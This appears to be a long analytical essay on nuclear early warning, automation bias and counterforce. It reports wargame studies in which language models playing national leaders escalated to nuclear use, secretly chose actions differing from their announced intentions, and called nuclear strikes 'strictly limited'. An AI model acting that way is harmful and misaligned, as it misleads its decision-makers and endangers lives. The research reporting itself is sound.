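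The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 started with a sensor. Soviet satellites watched American missile fields from the side, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Engineers had chosen this angle to prevent false alarms from sunlight, but it may have helped to cause this one. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. They guess that high clouds over Malmstrom could have reflected sunlight into the sensor. This is compatible with a Soviet military commission's finding, reported by Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult light.

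The computer reported five launches in all. Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for an attack, and he knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Radar alone would have given Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. Podvig doubts that they added much usable time, because the Soviet Union had no radars abroad that could confirm a satellite report early.

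Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig considers this very unlikely. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help. If they had believed it, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which switched on the links that carry a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig's version is more convincing because it follows the actual procedure, although he concedes that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A country that launches on warning would not have the safeguard of waiting for explosions.

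On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. It was a Black Brant XII that scientists had launched to study the northern lights. To a radar with poor resolution, its upper stages looked like those of an American Trident submarine missile. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but Forden and colleagues point out that it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded Russian radars just before a larger attack. Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected them.

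Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Their satellites showed that no missiles had left the American silos, but this did not rule out an attack from the oceans. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Software that matched radar tracks with announced launches could have helped.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal for consulting commanders and sending the preliminary command. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that on the day after the launch Yeltsin's staff only showed him how the briefcase worked.

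### How much an alarm proves

Even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others calculated from them below. In a million days there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a real attack only about 0.1% of the time. The general formula is:

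*chance that an alarm is real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here p is the chance of an attack that day, d is the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. If a crisis raises p to one in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50%, even though the sensor is no better.

The real American system raised alarms far more often than this imaginary sensor. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers discussed a possible threat to North America, or about one every four days. Four incidents brought in more senior officers. Two were the equipment failures of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two were an old rocket body falling from orbit, which a radar misidentified as a missile, and a Soviet training launch of four missiles, one of which seemed to be on an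 unusual course. None reached the last stage, a conference that includes the president. If serious false alarms came at the rate of these four, about one every 137 days, an alarm in the crisis would have about a 12% chance of being a real attack.

Autonomous reconnaissance affects this calculation before any missile is launched. In the blockade crisis, the alert about the eleven launchers raises the leader's estimate of p. If sunlight then sets off a satellite alarm, officers who would have dismissed it in a quiet week may take it for the attack they were expecting. Podvig thinks Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis. Reconnaissance can also have the opposite effect, since pictures of quiet garrisons would lower p and make a false alarm easier to recognise.

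Better software could make alarms more reliable. If it cut false alarms to one per 10,000 days, an alarm in the crisis would mean an attack about 91% of the time. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the probability that an alarm means an attack.

Leaders may be more willing to act on a more reliable alarm, even when it is false. Suppose a leader would launch on warning only if an attack seemed at least 80% likely. An alarm from the original sensor would never be enough, since in the crisis it is right only half the time. An alarm from the better software would be enough, so one of the remaining false alarms could start a war. With fewer false alarms, officers would also have less experience of doubting the system. According to Podvig, a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and officers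 at all but one recognised the mistake.

### When two sensors share a mistake

A second sensor can make an alarm much more convincing. If it is as good as the first and its errors are completely independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. When both sound an alarm in peacetime, the chance of a real attack rises from 0.1% with one sensor to about 50%.

This gain depends heavily on the two sensors raising false alarms independently. The table shows what happens when the second sensor is more likely than chance to repeat a false alarm from the first, for instance because both use the same software.

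| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Chance of attack in peacetime if both sound | Chance of attack in a crisis if both sound |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 (independent) | About 50% | 99.9% |
| Once in 100 | About 9% | 99% |
| Once in 10 | About 1% | 91% |
| Every second time | About 0.2% | 66% |
| Every time | About 0.1% | 50% |

In peacetime, a second sensor loses most of its value if it repeats just one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms. In a crisis it remains useful at higher rates of overlap, but officers would rarely know which row of the table applied to them. They would have to estimate the overlap from past joint failures, which are rare, and the records would not include faults that had never occurred.

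Two sensors are independent only with respect to particular faults. In 1983 a second satellite with the same view of Malmstrom could have detected the same reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently began the next year to keep a satellite over the eastern Atlantic, which viewed the missile fields from a very different angle. At least one of the two views would be free of reflections at any moment. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command received data from the satellites and some radars directly, as well as through NORAD. The direct line relied on the same sensors as NORAD, so it could not have exposed a sensor error, but it bypassed the faulty chip.

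Software can give a radar and an infrared satellite a shared source of error, even though the two would otherwise fail separately. If engineers train the software for both on the same simulated attacks, an error in the simulation can affect both results.

Waiting for two sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 99% of attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 98% of the time, so the share of attacks missed rises from 1% to about 2%. Chinese officials who mainly fear a missed attack may find this hard to accept.

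### What warning software can learn from

Engineers have plenty of real data for teaching software to recognise a rocket launch. American warning satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and they also record many things that are not missiles. The American satellites that Forden and colleagues described in 2000 divided the Earth's surface into squares about a kilometre wide and compared the light from each one every ten seconds. In that time a missile would usually have moved to another square, while most natural glare would have stayed in the same one. Russia sent nearly all its raw satellite data to the ground, so by 2000 it had more than 15 years of data on clouds and reflections. Software trained on such records might well recognise the glare that caused the alarm of 1983.

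Engineers have only simulations of nuclear attacks, and these reflect what their designers expect an enemy to do. In 1983 Petrov expected an attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so he rejected a report of five. Software trained only on massive attacks might have done the same, and been right. But in 1995 the danger that Forden and colleagues describe was a single missile sent ahead of the main attack to blind the radars, and the same software might have dismissed such a missile.

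Simulated data can also cause alarms if it gets into the live system, as it did in November 1979. Podvig describes two similar Soviet cases. In January 1978 a commander in the Far East was showing his radar station to a senior party official and ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Command centres as far up as the General Staff received an alarm of a missile attack from China, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the station was using the path of an American missile for calibration, and a computer processed it as a real attack. More simulated training and testing would give such data more chances to reach the live system, unless the military kept it on separate equipment. NORAD opened a separate test site in September 1980.

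An enemy may also try to deceive the software, and Horowitz notes that a third party could too, by hacking a warning system or feeding it false signals. The obvious danger is a faked attack, but false alarms could also hide a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the stray data so well in 1980 could have coped if a real attack had followed. In the illustrative crisis, an enemy that caused ten times as many false alarms would reduce the chance that any given alarm was real from 50% to about 9%. Officers could then reasonably ignore the next alarm, which would give the enemy a chance to attack.

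Fear of deception also limits the use of the rival's own warning data, a promising source of independent evidence. In September 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to cooperate on early warning. The Americans offered to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers could see each other's displays, but little came of it. Forden and colleagues ask whether Russian leaders would believe American data during a suspected American surprise attack. Some Russians also suspected that the United States wanted the centre to study the weaknesses of their system.

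Strategic warning is harder still for software to assess, since preparations for defence and attack can look alike. During the June 1980 alarm, American crews started their bombers' engines and a command aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater called the bomber alert prudent because it would have helped the aircraft survive an attack. Soviet software monitoring those bases could have identified every movement correctly and still indicated that an attack was coming. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to such an alert and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

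### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

The KGB's VRYAN program, which compared Soviet and American strength to judge whether a pre-emptive strike was needed, shows how hard it is to check such a warning. It was meant to be an objective measure, according to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and lists military, political and economic indicators among its inputs. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reports that the board counted over 40,000 weighted elements.

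Intelligence officers slanted their reports towards their leaders' fears, but accurate reports would not have removed every source of bias, because somebody still had to decide how much each element in the model counted. A model of relative strength can also signal growing danger when the rival has done nothing threatening. If the Soviet economy fell behind, for example, the Soviet score could drop even though no American missile had moved.

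A false score would also have been much harder to expose than the false alarms from NORAD. In November 1979 officers could see from satellite data within minutes that no missiles were in flight, but no single observation could show that VRYAN had the balance of power wrong. The program would have been especially dangerous if its users wanted to strike first. A declassified CIA article argues that Soviet leaders wanted such warning so they could attack new American missile sites before the Americans could use them.

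VRYAN is easy to confuse with Operation RYaN, a much larger effort by human spies to detect signs of a Western first strike. Yuri Andropov announced the operation to KGB officers in 1981, according to the National Security Archive (2018). *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the East German foreign intelligence service worked on the operation with the KGB until 1989. The program and the operation were connected. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, reports that the KGB used a computer program that was already several years old to prepare an estimate in early 1981, when the largely hidden first phase of the war scare began.

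Historians disagree about how serious the war scare was in autumn 1983, when NATO held its Able Archer exercise. The advisory board thought that Soviet leaders relied heavily on the computer model at the time. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched it calmly. The National Security Archive published Soviet documents that support the account of Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB defector who was the source of much of the story, and show that worries about war had reached the Politburo and the General Staff.

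These findings conflict less than they appear to. Soviet leaders could have worried about war that autumn without believing that Able Archer was the start of one. The KGB could have been running a computer model before its spy network was ready to supply the data. In March 1984, President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviet leaders' fear was real or propaganda. The National Security Archive concludes from its documents that it was both. The evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid is stronger than the evidence that a computer model caused their fear.

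## Whether people judge machine warnings well under pressure

In the false alarms between 1979 and 1995, officers checked or doubted what their equipment reported, and nobody launched. These cases are too few to show how often people would question a warning. In experiments, researchers can give the same warning to hundreds of people and count how many accept it, but the participants don't believe that a war depends on their answer.

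Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong instruction from a machine (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. In the blockade crisis, an officer with automation bias might report eleven missile launchers without looking closely at the photograph, or stop checking the garrisons that the program had not flagged. An officer with algorithm aversion might dismiss a correct alert as a glitch.

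Both tendencies have played a part in fatal accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also mention an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Operators who do what their organisation taught them may not be misjudging the machine, so automation bias is only part of the explanation.

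In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress. More human control would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crew's judgement failed.

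### A computer aid in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

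Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and map were always right. The students could therefore catch every mistake by checking another part of the same screen.

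Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Yet on average they guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

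The aid still improved the overall score because it handled most events correctly. That may justify its errors in a cockpit, where pilots handle many small tasks, but in nuclear warning the harm from officers believing a single false alarm could outweigh the benefit of years of correct reports.

The missed events also weaken the optimists' hope that pictures of quiet garrisons will reassure leaders. If analysts stop looking at pictures that the software has not flagged, the absence of a flag gives leaders less reason for confidence.

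Skitka then examined why people follow wrong instructions. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner in which the computer indicated that one engine was failing and the gauges indicated that it was the other. The students knew how often each source was right. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. The distance to the nearest airport made no difference. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator probably followed the computer because they had not checked their other instruments, rather than because they had checked them and trusted the computer more.

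Students are a poor substitute for trained crews, but professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of modern airliners for both kinds of error. Skitka reports that a related simulator study found automation bias even in two-pilot crews.

### Whether experience helps

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI judge its advice better. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

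In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% among people who knew somewhat more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. A military unit that has just received new software might follow the same pattern. Horowitz similarly expects trust in a technology to rise too high before it settles.

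However, the percentages measure switching, and a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the AI well. The survey also compared different people at one moment rather than following them as they learned, so it cannot show that a short course on AI would make officers more credulous. That possibility is worth testing before a military relies on such a course.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, and the civilians about 18%, in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as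 extensively tested, while the civilians hardly responded to this description.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets knew more about AI and identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians. The estimates adjust for these differences, but people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The civilians also took part three years earlier, before AI tools became so common. A 22-year-old cadet also has far less experience than a general who has spent decades in missile warning.

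Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%. These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. Keeping a correct answer is not algorithm aversion, so the experiment is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

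The cadets followed far fewer wrong instructions than Skitka's students, who followed about 65%. The design of the two experiments may explain much of the gap. Skitka's students were busy with several tasks and received instructions from an aid that was nearly always right. The cadets had one task and gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Committing to an answer first may protect people from automation bias, although neither experiment tested this directly.

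A missile-warning officer's position is closer to the students', because the machine's report arrives first and is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. More accurate warning software would make fewer mistakes, but officers might catch a smaller share of them.

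### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied a much more frightening decision than identifying an aircraft in a survey. In their virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, a participant plays the American president and learns that early-warning systems have detected nuclear missiles heading for the United States. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from IFSH, the German institute where Kütt works, the participant has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between five million and 45 million people. Fifteen minutes is about twice as long as a real president would have during a Russian attack on Blair's timeline.

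Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations, and concluded that the results cast doubt on American nuclear policy's assumption that a president would decide rationally. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, which reproduces a press report, quotes Kütt as saying that most participants chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond.

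These results are hard to interpret because the sample size and the size of Kütt's majority are unclear. The programme expected to have results in 2024, but a full account does not seem to have appeared. To show that time pressure caused the choices, the researchers would also need to compare them with the choices of people who had, say, an hour to decide. The simulation is better evidence of how people respond to a warning than of whether they can tell a false warning from a real one.

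Many people accept nuclear strikes even without a deadline. Scientific American describes a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. About 56% approved of a nuclear strike that would save 20,000 American troops and kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% still approved if it would kill two million. Answering a survey is much easier than ordering a strike, but the study suggests that the choices in The Nuclear Biscuit may partly reflect attitudes people already held.

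The list of options may matter as much as the time limit. In the press account of The Nuclear Biscuit, participants were given three options, and those who wanted to do nothing had to reject all three. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports, without giving figures, that in experiments on nuclear decisions many people choose not to launch when that is listed as an option, while most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. If the finding is sound, a decision-support system could influence a president just through the options it displays, even if everything it reported about the attack was correct.

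Horowitz and Kahn's survey offers some controlled evidence on time pressure. In the harder rounds, which cut the time from ten seconds to seven and hid more of the aircraft, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. Some may have switched because they could see less rather than because they were rushed. Losing three seconds also puts people under far less pressure than a missile attack would.

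### Language models in the leader's place

Researchers have also run simulated crises in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make all the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model governed one imaginary country apiece for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

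All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when no conflict existed at the start. They tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

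A second study from 2024, *Human vs. Machine* by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, responded strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to adjust properly to different kinds of opponent.

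Payne's own study used the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

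In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals. The table shows how often each model went further. Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, counting two for each game a model played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
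| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused some of the change. A fairer test would be to run the same crisis twice and change only the deadline.

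The design of the game may also have encouraged escalation. Payne described one country's leadership as risk-tolerant, and some scenarios presented the crisis as a last opportunity or a threat to the regime's survival. A model could win by gaining territory, even after using nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so the results cannot show whether experts given the same instructions would have been more restrained. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

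All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, so tests of this kind need to be repeated often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, evaluates leading models in scenarios that include escalation and arms control.

A more basic problem is that a model playing a leader differs from a person advised by a model. No nuclear-armed government is known to have given a language model the authority to launch, and if a model only advises, a person still has to decide whether to strike. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders might come to rely on such advice and follow it with little thought. To test this, researchers would need to put people in a simulated crisis, give only some of them a model as an adviser, and compare the two groups' decisions.

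Until somebody runs that experiment, the simulations are most useful for deciding how to test AI advisers. A model that recommends restraint in a trial without a time limit might recommend escalation when it has a deadline. Its language could also mislead a hurried reader. In one game, GPT-5.2 proposed several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited".

### Training, displays and dissent

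Some experimental evidence suggests that teaching people how automated systems fail makes them less likely to follow wrong instructions. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, while those who had learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. The students taught about automation bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce the number of events they missed.

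Three simpler measures had no measurable effect. Skitka told some students that they must check every instruction, added the word "Verify" to the instructions on some screens, and gave some students a co-pilot. The co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, much as a colleague on a real watch would have other work to do. Nuclear procedures often rely on a second person to catch mistakes, but this experiment suggests that a second person who sees the same screen and is also busy may add little protection.

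Another remedy is to change what the screen displays. When a satellite detects a bright source of heat, the software can report a "flash", which is close to what the sensor measured, or a "missile strike", which is a conclusion about the cause. An officer who reads "flash" has to ask what caused it. The best evidence for this approach is indirect. In the engine experiment, students judged well when they saw the computer's advice beside the gauge readings and knew how reliable each was. A warning screen could likewise show the heat signal, the radar result and the software's assessment together, with the error rate of each. But nobody knows how often the software would miss a real nuclear attack, so any figure shown for that would be a guess.

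People can misunderstand a reported measurement, as happened with the valve light at Three Mile Island. Interpreting raw measurements also takes time. An analyst studying a photograph of the eleven launchers has that time, but an officer with three minutes to assess a missile launch may not.

Software could also present the case against an alarm, as Sankaran proposed for missile alerts, by looking for innocent reasons why the launchers had left their garrison. No one appears to have tested such software in a realistic warning task. Skitka's findings give some reason to think it could help, because her students made mistakes when they failed to look at contrary evidence, and the program would show officers that evidence. It would need to cite something specific, such as a scheduled exercise or a radar that had detected nothing. A program that attached a general objection to every alert would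 resemble the "Verify" prompt, and officers would probably learn to ignore it.

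## Whether better surveillance exposes missiles and submarines to attack

The blockade crisis might become more dangerous even if the software identified the eleven launchers correctly and officers judged its alert well, because a state that can find its rival's launchers may be able to destroy them. Better reconnaissance can therefore weaken the rival's second-strike capability, however much time it gives either leader to think.

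Lieber and Press (2017) made the best-known version of this argument in *The New Era of Counterforce*. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for instance), by moving and hiding them, and by owning many of them. Lieber and Press think accurate weapons have undermined hardening, modern sensors have undermined moving and hiding, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have weakened the protection that large numbers gave.

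Missiles have become much more accurate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary for policymakers, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% in 2017. If failures are independent, two warheads would destroy a silo 99% of the time. Two aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about two intact on average, and three at each would probably leave none. In the past, a warhead that missed could still explode and destroy the next one coming in. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that Lieber and Press expect accurate weapons to remove this problem. They also expect attackers to use smaller warheads that explode high enough to avoid fallout, which would kill fewer civilians and make a first strike more tempting.

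An attacker can keep aiming more warheads at a silo because the silo does not move. Extra warheads help much less against a launcher whose position the attacker does not know, so an attack on hidden forces can achieve only as much as the attacker's reconnaissance allows.

Lieber and Press tested this limit by mapping how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. In Horowitz and colleagues' summary of the calculation, satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and, together with long-range drones and other sensors, would provide enough information to track mobile launchers in real time. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors would make such a search easier now. Ludvik points to a footnote in which they concede that the North Korean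 result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

### How far a launcher can drive between two pictures

Warning requires much less information than an attack. A satellite that passes once a day can show that eleven launchers have left their garrison, and this may be all the warning a worried leader needs. To destroy the launchers, an attacker has to know where they will be when the weapons land.

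A launcher that drives at speed *v* for time *t* after its last sighting can be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)². For illustration, the table assumes a speed of 40 km/h and a warhead that disables any launcher within three kilometres.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance the launcher can cover | Area it could be in | Warheads needed to cover that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 square km | 1 |
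| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | At least 12 |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 804 square km | At least 29 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 square km | At least 45 |

The area a mobile launcher could be in grows with the square of the time since it was sighted, so halving that time cuts the area to a quarter. But that time includes the weapon's flight. If software finds a launcher within a minute and a missile from a nearby submarine takes another 14 minutes to reach it, the launcher has had 15 minutes to drive away. Besides faster software, the attacker therefore needs a weapon that is already close, or one that can change course in flight as new sightings come in.

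The circles overstate the attacker's difficulty in one way, because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads. In a valley with a single road, a launcher that has driven for 15 minutes could be anywhere along 20 km of road, which four of the same warheads could cover. A country with few suitable roads is much easier to watch than one with many.

A drone can watch a road continuously, without the gaps between satellite passes, but hills can block its view. A drone 18 km up and 150 km away sees the ground at a shallow angle, so a ridge 500 metres high would hide a strip of valley between four and five kilometres wide behind it. Flying directly overhead solves this but exposes the drone to air defences.

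*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, is the most thorough quantitative study of satellites. He designed constellations of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect mobile missile launchers, and modelled attacks on both a major nuclear power and a weaker one. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and the system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures, some of which states already have, could defeat it. MacDonald therefore thinks radar satellites are unlikely to do much to undermine mobile missiles. Satellites may have become cheaper to build and launch since he wrote, which would weaken his argument about cost more than his argument about countermeasures.

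Horowitz and colleagues raise a different objection to Lieber and Press's calculation, which assumes that the attacker's sensors and data links all work and that the defender does not interfere with them. Those assumptions fit a surprise attack in peacetime better than a nuclear strike that grows out of a conventional war, when both sides would already be attacking satellites and drones.

Yet a peacetime attacker would hardly need to track launchers. Pimpale notes in the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most nuclear weapons in peacetime sit in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose positions are known, which leaves only a handful of submarines at sea to find. Mobile launchers are therefore easiest to destroy before a crisis gives anyone a reason to attack them. Once the launchers in the blockade crisis leave their garrison, they become much safer, unless the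 other side can follow them. A leader who learns that the rival can do so can no longer count on that safety, which is the main benefit of sending them out.

### Why an attacker has to find nearly everything

Even very good tracking can leave an attacker exposed to retaliation. Suppose, again for illustration, that a state has 40 mobile launchers and an attack has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and on average two launchers survive. The attacker would need a success rate of about 98.3% against each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all.

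As with false alarms, it matters whether the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all 40 succeeded or failed together, for example because they all depended on one tracking program, the attacker would destroy every launcher 95% of the time and none of them 5% of the time. The average number of survivors would still be two. A reckless leader might prefer that gamble, though a single undiscovered error in the program would leave the whole force able to retaliate.

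An attacker also has to know how many launchers there are. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed North Korea had deployed "10 or fewer" intercontinental missiles, although outside analysts could identify between 17 and 21 apparently complete launchers and at least 27 more in production. The agency may have had secret information that explains the difference. But if the United States planned an attack on 10 launchers and there were 20, the other 10 would survive even if it tracked the first 10 perfectly.

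Shorter-range missiles make the attacker's task even larger. North Korea has more than 200 launchers for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), and it has prepared to build substantially more. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, about ten of 200 would survive. Most of the missiles probably carry conventional warheads, but an attacker who could not tell which launchers had nuclear ones would have to target them all.

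How much this protects North Korea depends on how many missiles must survive to deter an attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that even a small chance of one surviving might be enough, because one missile could destroy a city. China's history supports their argument. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled Soviet and American first strikes on China's forces at three dates between 1984 and 2010 and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He infers that Chinese leaders set a very low bar for effective deterrence. Neither country attacked, though we can't tell from Wu's model whether fear of Chinese retaliation was the reason.

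Lieber and Press have a good answer, which is that leaders do not always compare a first strike with peace. If a rival has threatened or begun to use nuclear weapons during a conventional war, a leader may prefer facing two surviving missiles to facing 40. In the earlier example of a first-strike threshold, the leader became readier to strike once an attack would destroy most, not necessarily all, of the rival's weapons.

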